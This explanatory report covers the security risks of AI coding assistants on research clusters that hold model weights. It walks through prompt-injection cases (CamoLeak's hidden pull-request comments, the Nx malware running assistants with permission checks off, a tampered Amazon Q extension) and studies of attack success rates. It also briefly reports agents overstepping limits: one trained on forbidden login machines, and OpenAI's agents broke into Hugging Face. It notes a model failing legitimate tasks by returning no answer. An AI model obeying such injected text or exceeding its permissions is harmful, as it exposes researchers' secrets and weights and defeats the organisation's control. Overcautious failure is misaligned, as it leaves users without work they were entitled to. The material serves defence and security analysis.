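# AI coding assistants and external model APIs in research environments that hold model weights

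## What are weight-holding research environments and coding assistants?

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a language model to suggest, explain or write code. Most assistants send the programmer's code, and any other text the model needs, over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own servers and sends back the answer. This is a particular security problem for people who build and study AI models, because their computers often also store model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

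A weight-holding research environment is the set of computers, storage and networks where researchers have access to model weights that their organisation wants to keep private. Its security team tries to limit what leaves the environment, but a coding assistant that depends on an outside model sends text out throughout the day.

### A day on a training cluster

Such an environment normally centres on a cluster, a large group of servers fitted with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters that Meta ran for its researchers, one with about 16,000 GPUs and one with about 8,000. To run a job, researchers submit a script and a request for some number of GPUs to a scheduler called Slurm, which queues the job and starts it when the GPUs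 are free. The larger cluster received about 7,200 jobs a day and the smaller about 4,400. Fewer than 1% of jobs used around 4,000 GPUs, and most were much smaller experiments.

A researcher might start the day by editing training code, for example to change how quickly the model learns at each stage, and then submit the job. Both tasks involve only text, although the job script often includes the path to a saved model. While the job runs, it writes logs of the model's error at each step, the training speed, warnings and crash messages. These logs don't contain weights either, but they can reveal a lot about the model's design and how well a new method works.

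A research environment comes to hold model weights when a job saves or loads a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model in training. In *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a system for training language models, a checkpoint consists of the model's parameters (the weights) and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Researchers save checkpoints so that they can resume a crashed run, test the model, or train it further.

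Engineers often load saved weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) reports how many times, over six months on one AI platform, a job needed a checkpoint in a different layout across GPUs from the one in which an earlier job had saved it. This happened 1,870 times when engineers resumed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), 13,080 times when they moved a model from one stage to the next, and 19,844 times when they evaluated one. These figures exclude loads where the layout stayed the same. Even so, they suggest that people on that platform used saved weights frequently between large training runs, and the counted loads were more often for testing a model than for training it.

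In principle, editing code, submitting jobs and reading logs involve only text, and only checkpoint work involves weights. But text and weights can be stored together, as on Meta's clusters, where one file system held both researchers' home directories and checkpoints. A program running under a researcher's account can read whatever the account can read, which on such a cluster may include both the code and the model.

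The best-known holders of protected weights are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. Outside evaluators may also hold weights if their tests need to look inside a model, but many test unreleased models only through an API, an interface that passes text to the model and back. Start-ups train their own models, and university groups train smaller ones or study weights that a company has lent them. Holders outside the frontier labs also matter for security. The research organisation RAND (2024) counted one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral, and both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers inside the labs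 sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

A group that works only with open-weight models has no weights to protect, because the models' developers have already published them, but it may well have unpublished methods.

### The parts of an assistant

A coding assistant has three parts: a client, a model, and a connection between them. The client is a program on the researcher's machine that gathers the text the model needs and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies. The connection is usually to an API at another company. A client sold under one company's brand may still work with other models. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the client of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads the address of its model from a settings file and works with any server that follows the same interface. The same client can therefore connect to OpenAI, to a relay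 that the researcher's employer runs, or to a model on a nearby server.

Assistants also differ in how much they do. Autocomplete proposes the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and works mainly from the open file. A chat assistant answers questions about code that the programmer pastes in or attaches, so a person chooses what to send. A coding agent finds its own material by reading files and running commands as it works through a task of many steps. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can access the files in the project folder and run any command that the user could run from the terminal, according to the company's documentation, *How Claude Code works*. By default, recent versions do not ask before each command. A classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

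An agent works in a loop. Suppose a researcher types a request to find out why last night's training run crashed.

1. The client sends the model this request, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools (one of which runs shell commands) and a note of the current folder.
2. The model returns a command that would print the end of the log file.
3. The client runs the command on the cluster, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
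4. The log shows that the job ran out of GPU memory. The model returns a request for the configuration file, and the client reads the file and sends its contents.
5. The model returns an edit that halves the number of examples the job processes at once, and then a command to resubmit the job. The client carries out both.
6. The model returns an ordinary message explaining the change. It contains no further command, so the loop ends.

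The model produces text but has no direct access to the cluster. The client turns that text into actions, using the researcher's permissions. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of these rounds. Each round adds to the conversation, which the client sends again with the next round.

### From autocomplete to default, 2021 to 2026

When GitHub released a preview of its Copilot assistant in 2021, it was an autocomplete tool, convenient but not essential. Chat assistants followed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 62% of the roughly 60,000 people who answered the question were using AI tools in their development work, up from 44% a year earlier. Use was higher among researchers. In *Developers get by with a little help from AI* (2024), a Stack Overflow poll of some 1,700 people in its community, 87% of academic researchers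 and 76% of AI developers used code assistants. The poll was small and its respondents chose to take part, so the exact percentages are not reliable, but they suggest that use was common in both groups. Almost three quarters of the poll's respondents did not know, or were unsure, whether their employer had an AI policy.

Clusters of the same period were built to restrict outgoing traffic. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is now a historical document, but it describes this kind of network well. The research environment ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, under Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many servers. Egress, the traffic leaving the environment, was blocked by default. Programs could reach only the internet addresses on an allowlist, which OpenAI kept short by using private links to cloud services. A researcher who wanted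 access to storage containing sensitive weights needed approval from more than one person, and the permission expired after a set period. Some higher-risk tasks ran behind an additional layer of isolation. OpenAI allowed exceptions where research required them, with other controls to compensate. It also used its own model, GPT-4, in the environment to suggest which access role a user should request, and people checked the suggestions.

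On a network like this, an ordinary assistant fails at the first request because its provider's address is not on the allowlist and the network blocks the connection. Somebody then has to decide whether to add the address. Few researchers would have pressed for this in 2021, but by 2024 most of them already used an assistant elsewhere, so the conflict became a practical problem around then.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some uses of frontier models in its research clusters that summer, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then began to require stronger isolation, designed so that one compromised program could not by itself open a path to the internet.

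JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, and its sample consists mostly of software developers rather than AI researchers, so the share on research clusters could be lower. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 44% of respondents strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% the year before.

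Some agents now carry out the research cycle themselves. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one on a shared Slurm cluster that edited code, submitted jobs, interpreted the results and wrote up the log. An edit took the agent less than a minute, and waiting in the queue was often the slowest step. Its instructions prohibited training on the login machines that all users share, but it did so once early in the project. The researchers then added a script that rejected such commands.

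### Weights and algorithmic insights

A research cluster holds two assets worth stealing, and a measure that protects one may do little for the other.

In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids that expense. The thief still has to pay the much smaller cost of running the model and needs to know its architecture, which might be possible to work out from the weights. RAND also said that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and a transfer that large is comparatively easy to notice or block.

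Algorithmic insights are the unpublished methods and know-how for building better models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term to cover a model's design, the way its developers train and refine it, and techniques for running it cheaply. They estimate that such advances have had roughly the same effect as tripling the available computing power each year. Insights are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some are so small that experts at the study's workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

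A thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen method yields no model but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before publication would have gained a lasting advantage, even though it would not have given them a model to deploy.

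This difference matters a great deal for coding assistants, which normally send source code, configuration files and logs. Terabytes of weights would be awkward to send this way, but many of the insights are written down in these files, and a new training method may fit in a single request. A limit on the volume of outgoing data could work well against the theft of weights, but it would not stop such a request.

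### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for the protection of weights comes from RAND, which graded systems by the strongest attacker they could be expected to stop:

- **SL1:** likely to stop amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** likely to stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, where the effort is moderate or the target incidental.
- **SL3:** likely to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
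- **SL4:** likely to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND lists measures for each level as a benchmark, not a compliance regime. It considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) now sets out a draft standard for it. Labs do not publish their level. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with some well below that. If that guess was right, many labs had not reached SL3, the first level that covers insiders. An agent running under a researcher's account has much the same access as an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a parallel five-level scale for insights,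 and think an organisation might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods.

An organisation that runs such a cluster can handle assistants in three broad ways. It can ban them from the environment. It can allow an outside model but route every request through a gateway, a server that checks and logs requests and can refuse them. Or it can host a model on its own hardware inside the environment, so that the client's requests never leave it.

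## What leaves the cluster when an assistant calls an outside model?

An outside model has no direct access to the cluster, so the client sends it far more than the researcher's question and selects most of the extra text itself. The question and the extra text together are the context of the request.

### The contents of a request

The researcher in the earlier example starts Claude Code in the project folder to find out why last night's training run crashed. Before the researcher types a word, the client has assembled several thousand tokens of context. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, about four characters of English.) Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows a simulated session that opens with 4,200 tokens of core instructions, which the user never sees. The client then adds the working folder, the operating system, the current code branch and the recent commits,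 which are saved changes with short descriptions. According to Anthropic, it also loads project notes from a file called CLAUDE.md and notes that the assistant saved in earlier sessions.

The core instructions are Anthropic's own text and reveal nothing about the group's work, but the rest may reveal a lot. People write a CLAUDE.md to explain a project to a newcomer, so it can easily be the clearest summary of the work in the folder. A commit description such as "new reward filter, maths score up 3 points" shows what the group tried and that it worked.

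Codex starts in much the same way. Bolin lists what the Codex client inserts before the user's message, including the folders the agent may write to and instructions collected from several of the user's files.

The client adds most of the context while the agent is working. It includes each file the agent reads, the results of each search and the output of each command. After a crash, this output usually includes an error trace, which lists the functions that were running, with file paths and often the lines of code themselves. Simpler tools collect less, but they also take context from outside the open file. GitHub's guide to Copilot mentions neighbouring or related files, file paths and the address of the code repository. For the chat version, it also mentions highlighted code and earlier questions and answers. A researcher who asks about one function may therefore send parts of a file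 they never mentioned.

An agent's client resends the conversation in every round, so the same text leaves the cluster many times. OpenAI's API lets a client refer back to a stored reply instead, but Bolin explains that Codex avoids this option, partly to support customers whose data OpenAI does not store. When the history gets too long, the client replaces it with a shorter version.

### A debugging session, line by line

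In the example, the agent read the end of the log and then the configuration file. The lines below are invented, but their fields are common in training code.

| Line sent to the provider | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| `num_layers: 96`, `hidden_size: 16384` | The model's size |
| `data: web_v7 0.46, code 0.27, synth_math 0.19, books 0.08` | The data mixture, almost a fifth of it synthetic mathematics |
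| `optimizer: muon, lr: 1.2e-4, weight_decay: 0.1` | How training adjusts the weights at each step |
| `seq_len: 8192, global_batch: 2048` | How much text the model sees at each step |
| `step 412000, loss 1.71` | How far the run has got and how well the model predicts text |
| `rank 3071 of 4096: CUDA out of memory` | The number of GPUs |
| `resume_from: /shared/heron/ckpt/step_411000` | The project's name and the location of its checkpoints |

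A reader who knows the field can use these numbers to estimate the model's size and how much data and compute its training has used. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has about 12 × *d*² parameters, where *d* is the hidden size. This model therefore has about 12 × 96 × 16,384², or 309 billion, parameters. Each step covers 2,048 × 8,192 tokens, about 16.8 million, so after 412,000 steps the model has trained on about 6.9 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run has used roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations so far. An unusual architecture would need a different formula, but the numbers for it would probably be in the same file.

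This exchange contains no model weights. The checkpoint path is useless to someone without access to the cluster, but it would save an intruder some searching.

The agent needed only a few of these lines to fix the memory error. The data mixture was irrelevant to the problem and left the cluster only because it was in the same file as the batch size. A group that keeps its data settings in a separate file would have sent less, at least until an agent had a reason to open that file too.

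### The size of weights and the size of a recipe

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 1 terabyte of weights. A context of 200,000 tokens, the maximum in Anthropic's simulated session, is about 0.8 megabytes at four bytes a token, so the weights are as large as 1.25 million full contexts. A client sending one full context every minute would need nearly two and a half years to send that much data. Some models accept longer contexts, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists one of one million tokens, which reduces the number to 250,000.

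A training recipe is tiny by comparison. Ten thousand lines of code at 40 characters a line come to 0.4 megabytes, which would fill half of a 200,000-token context. The configuration file in the example would take a few hundred tokens.

The client resends the history with each request, so the volume of traffic is a poor guide to how much has leaked. If an agent makes 200 requests while its context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, it sends about 80 megabytes, but only 0.8 megabytes of this is distinct text, any part of which could contain the training recipe.

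Size is less of a barrier for small models. The weights of a model with 10 billion parameters, again at one byte each, would fill 12,500 full contexts, which a client could send in under nine days at one a minute. This wouldn't happen by accident, because an agent that is fixing code has no reason to print a checkpoint into the conversation, and the outside model could do nothing useful with the numbers. An attacker who controls an agent could steal the weights without sending anything through the conversation.

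Ordinary use of an assistant thus threatens insights far more than weights. Insights also leak through people. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought such leaks were highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, and the study lists careless conversations and conference talks among the major risks. But a colleague who talks too much at a conference will usually reveal only the outline of an idea, while a coding assistant sends the exact settings and working code every day with the employer's approval.

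### Telemetry and code indexes

The client also makes connections unrelated to answering the question. Some carry telemetry, automatic reports on how a program is running. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends Anthropic measurements such as response times and usage patterns, without code or file paths, and sends error reports to another company, Sentry. Both are on by default for customers of Anthropic's own API. They are off by default in most set-ups that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. An administrator can switch them off everywhere.

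User feedback sends much more data. The `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. After a satisfaction survey, the client may also ask whether Anthropic can look at the session. If the user agrees, the client removes text that matches known API key patterns and uploads the rest, including source code and file contents, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. Customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store requests and replies after processing, are not asked to share their sessions. Other organisations can disable both features, and on a research cluster there is little reason to leave them on.

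Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic to check it against a list of unsafe sites. It does this even when the model runs on another company's cloud or when other non-essential traffic is turned off. On a network that blocks Anthropic's address, fetching pages fails until an administrator allows the address or turns off the check. Claude Code also keeps a plain-text copy of each session on the researcher's machine, for 30 days by default. This copy stays on the cluster, but anyone who can read the researcher's home directory can read everything the agent has seen.

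Some assistants index code so that they can search it by meaning. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, does this. The client uploads the whole project in small chunks, including files that no one has asked about. Cursor's servers turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then discard the code and may store the embeddings. When the researcher asks a question, the server finds the embeddings closest to it and tells the client where the matching code is. The client then sends that code back with the request.

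The stored index may also be more sensitive than Cursor suggests. Cursor says in *Privacy and Data Governance* that nobody can turn the embeddings back into source code, but an account of the system reminded Willison (2025), a software developer, of a paper titled *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Cursor's two documents also differ on whether it stores file names or only obscured file paths. A security team would be safer treating the index as a copy of the code. Cursor stores the index for six weeks after the last activity, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Has anybody had to try to cleanup after having privacy mode disabled?*.

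Agents that run in the vendor's cloud need a working copy of the repository, so even more leaves the cluster. Cursor stores an encrypted copy while its cloud agent runs and deletes it afterwards. Claude Code on the web clones the repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages.

### What the provider does with the text

Providers usually keep business customers' requests for about a month. Anthropic's standard period for Claude Code on its commercial plans is 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, according to its data guide. The API that Codex uses also stores replies for 30 days unless the request turns storage off. For Copilot Chat outside the code editor, the typical period is 28 days, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot data*.

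*API and data retention*, which describes Anthropic's API as of late 2026, says the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. That is hard to reconcile with the 30-day retention period in *Data usage*, so a customer who cares about the difference should have the retention period specified in the contract.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. Personal accounts have different terms, which apply instead of the employer's when a researcher logs in with one on the cluster. Anthropic lets users of its consumer plans choose whether it may train on their data, including what they send through Claude Code, and keeps the data for five years if they allow training. Cursor may train on code when its Privacy Mode is off.

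A request may also pass through several companies. Cursor routes every request through its own servers, even when customers supply their own key for a model provider, because it assembles the final prompt there. If Privacy Mode is off, some firms that run models for Cursor, including Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks, may temporarily store requests and replies. When OpenAI's customers choose processing in the US or Europe, OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service to decrypt their requests in that region. If an agent uses a tool on a third party's server, that party's storage rules apply to whatever the tool receives.

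Some of the provider's employees may read part of the data it keeps. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the procedure for the company's most capable models. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

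Zero data retention removes most of this storage, but customers need the provider's approval to get it, and both companies make exceptions:

- Anthropic may keep flagged requests and replies for up to two years, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers in any case, as Anthropic notes in its privacy guidance.
- Some features need storage to work, such as uploaded files and jobs that run in batches, and the agreement does not cover them.
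- OpenAI can withdraw the option for particular models and customers, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then review requests that its classifiers flag.
- OpenAI may hold the intermediate results of processing a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours, so that its servers don't have to process a repeated history from scratch.

The exception for flagged content probably matters more to safety researchers than to most customers. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities writes a lot of text that looks like misuse, so its requests are more likely to set off a classifier.

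In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models to most customers and began keeping their requests for 30 days. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone tries hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. Two months later, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for such patterns automatically while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, so that OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) treated this as another split between the two rivals, but in September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design, with logs kept in the customer's own cloud account and alerts sent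 to the customer's staff. By late 2026 both companies' documentation listed these arrangements for eligible customers.

These agreements limit what a later break-in or court order at the provider could expose. The provider still receives the text, because its servers must process every request to answer it. An AI developer that uses a rival's model is therefore sending its methods to that rival and relying on a promise it has little means of checking.

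### The 2025 preservation order

A court can also override a provider's deletion schedule. In 2025, The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to keep conversations as possible evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation in January, but on 13 May she directed OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

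The order's text named no exempt customers. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it applied in practice to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers without a zero data retention agreement. The court clarified on 27 May that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI counted ChatGPT Edu as exempt too. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

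The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had named. In October, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the saved data and that it was not handing the data to the newspaper or the court at that time.

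If a research group in the United States sent its training code through the ordinary API that June, OpenAI would therefore have kept a copy well beyond the usual 30 days. This did not break OpenAI's terms, which allow longer storage where the law requires it.

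## How can an attacker use an assistant to steal from a research cluster?

A research group chooses the provider that stores its code, but an assistant also gives outsiders a way in, because it reads private files, takes in text that strangers have written, and can send data out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three abilities.

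A coding agent on a training cluster usually has three abilities that an attacker can use to steal from it. It can open whatever the researcher's account can open. It can read untrusted text in web pages, bug reports and open-source libraries, and AI research depends heavily on public code. It can also send data to the model's provider and to any other address the network permits. An allowlist limits where the agent can send data, but an attacker may be able to misuse even an approved provider's address.

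A model receives its user's instructions and the files it reads as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably identify which instructions to follow. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them.

Besides weights and algorithmic insights, a thief on a cluster will look for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. An access key, unlike the weights, is only a short line of text, and a thief who has one may be able to download the model from outside the cluster. This works only if the storage accepts outside connections and the key opens it without further approval.

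Attackers already search for such keys. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks across the internet, found that scanning tools look for the credentials of AI assistants as well as those of cloud services. It also lists probes for the file where Hugging Face's software stores a user's access token. If a group keeps unreleased models in a private Hugging Face repository, an attacker with that token could download the weights.

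### Hidden instructions: CamoLeak

In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website. The company's *CamoLeak* describes an attack that used it. Mayraz hid instructions in the description of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, using a comment that GitHub does not display. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, the assistant followed the hidden instructions with that user's permissions. It searched the user's private repositories and sent what it found to Mayraz's server through GitHub's own image service, with nothing visible in the user's chat.

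A demonstration attack on GitHub Copilot Chat extracted private source code and the description of an unpatched security flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, it also obtained keys for Amazon's cloud. By 14 August, GitHub had fixed the problem by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) lists press coverage from 8 October.

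GitHub's fix blocked the route for sending data out. Willison had noticed that vendors usually respond this way, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never follow instructions planted in the text it reads.

Copilot Chat could reach only what its user kept on GitHub, so an attacker using CamoLeak could steal code and any credentials stored with it, but not checkpoints on a cluster. An injection into an agent that runs commands could also make the agent read a storage key from a settings file or start uploading a checkpoint. On a network that blocks outgoing traffic by default, the upload would fail unless the attacker knew of a permitted destination that would accept the data.

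Real attacks of this kind are rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues (bug reports or requests), pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access keys, and 19 were in repositories belonging to six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. When they checked again in November, 34 of the 43 were still online and intact.

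The count excludes instructions in plain sight and any in code or agent configuration files, so the true number is higher. But the most common specific target was an agent that sorts incoming bug reports, which would normally run far from any training cluster. Nakibly and Babo recommend that such agents hold no secrets and have no more access than their task requires. This is hard to do for a research agent, because its job is to work on the private code.

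### How often prompt injection works

Published success rates range from below 1% to above 80%, mostly because tests differ in what the attacker controls and what counts as one attempt.

The highest success rates come from attacks that put malicious instructions in a rule file, which holds standing guidance for the assistant. This gives the attacker a large advantage because the assistant is supposed to obey that file. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) used a test called *AIShellJack* to try 314 malicious instructions on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot in five real codebases. The test gave the assistant an ordinary task and recorded the commands it ran. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

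The lowest figures come from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. In the coding scenarios, the rate across all models was 2.5%. Some of these scenarios used copies of public libraries for training language models, which an agent on a research cluster might open.

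A 0.5% success rate understates the risk because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which passes one half at 139 attempts. They aren't really independent, since some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios, while at least one attack succeeded in each of the other 13. Willison similarly argues that the 95% catch rate some commercial filters advertise is a failing grade in web security.

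The contest participants also had more information than most thieves would. They saw the conversation that preceded the attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The researcher's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 real repositories and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 1,920 times across them. They left a secret on each test machine and counted an attack as successful when the secret reached their server.

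| Task given to the agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

When Zhu and colleagues added security rules to the agent's instructions, it warned the user more often, but the rules did not clearly reduce thefts. The warning often came after the malicious code had run. The high figure for running tests needs careful interpretation because the attackers' code was in the test files or in scripts that those files started. A person who ran the same tests without reading them would probably have lost the secret too.

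*CARI* (2026) tested attacks that reach an agent while it works, and compared finished products with a bare research agent that used the same models. With GPT-5.4-mini, attacks succeeded 84.7% of the time in the bare agent and 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded 98.0% of the time in the bare agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products always followed an instruction to collect the machine's IP address, but never one to add a login key for the attacker. The attacks that failed most often contained obviously security-related words, so the products may have been reacting to the wording more than to the harm.

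Newer models do much better against the attacks now in circulation. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, using simulated tools and one response per attack. Four of the five models never carried out the hidden instruction. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the smallest and fastest, complied wholly or partly with eight attacks (19%). No model complied when the hidden comments were removed from the text. However, Opus 5.5 returned no answer at all in 22 of the 43 cases, so the legitimate task failed too.

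The replayed attacks were fixed texts, but a determined thief would keep changing the wording until something worked, as the contest participants did. The replay is therefore good evidence about ordinary attackers but weak evidence about the state-backed groups that a frontier lab worries about.

Few tests run the same attacks on an older and a newer model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap is probably due to selection, because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten the older model. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Codex was among the most vulnerable set-ups with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Models have improved, but a security team should still assume that some injection will eventually work on the agent it has installed.

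### A tampered extension: Amazon Q

An attacker can alter the assistant itself instead of tricking a model. In July 2025 an attacker did this to the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub credential with too much access, which was held by the system that built the extension. The attacker used the credential to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

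The planted code tried to call Amazon Q's command-line assistant, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. It was meant to destroy data rather than steal it. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes commands for deleting the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error prevented the code from working, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. AWS revoked the credential, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to remove every copy of the old version.

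The attack did no damage only because the attacker made a mistake. An extension normally runs with its user's permissions, so working code in the same position could have read source code, credentials and any weights the researcher could open. Moving large weights out would still have required a suitable network destination, but the attacker could have sent a key or a training recipe almost anywhere the network allowed.

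A legitimate extension can also have a flaw that lets an attacker in. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes one in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. If a user opened a malicious project folder and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration could run automatically. SC Media reported that these commands could have stolen active cloud credentials. It also reported that AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May. Researchers routinely open project folders from strangers when they download code to reproduce a result.

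### Malware that uses the assistant: Nx

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool downloaded about four million times a week. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported that the versions stayed online for just over five hours and may have exposed thousands of developers.

The theft began as soon as someone installed the package. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) explains that the attackers exploited a long-established weakness, that a package can run a script during installation. Their script collected login keys, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for the command-line assistants of Anthropic, Google and Amazon, ran any it found with permission checks switched off, and prompted them to search the machine for sensitive files. Kurmi called this the first documented case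 of malware using such assistants for reconnaissance and theft.

The malware uploaded the data it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. CyberInsider's *Supply chain attack hits Nx npm package with 4.6M weekly downloads* reports that GitHub began disabling the repositories the next morning. The package registry no longer carries the malicious versions, and Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* told affected users to replace their credentials immediately.

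The advice came too late for some victims. In a second wave, the attackers used GitHub credentials stolen in the first to make private repositories public, exposing the code in them, according to *s1ngularity* by the software developer kfchou. On a research cluster, an attacker could similarly steal a storage key and then use it to get the weights.

Malware on a researcher's machine can also read weights directly if the researcher's account has access to them. It can get information from an assistant without starting it, by reading the session transcripts that Claude Code saves.

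### Fake model endpoints

Clients such as Codex let the user change the endpoint (the address where a model accepts requests), so a developer looking for a free or cheap model may send an agent's work to a stranger's server.

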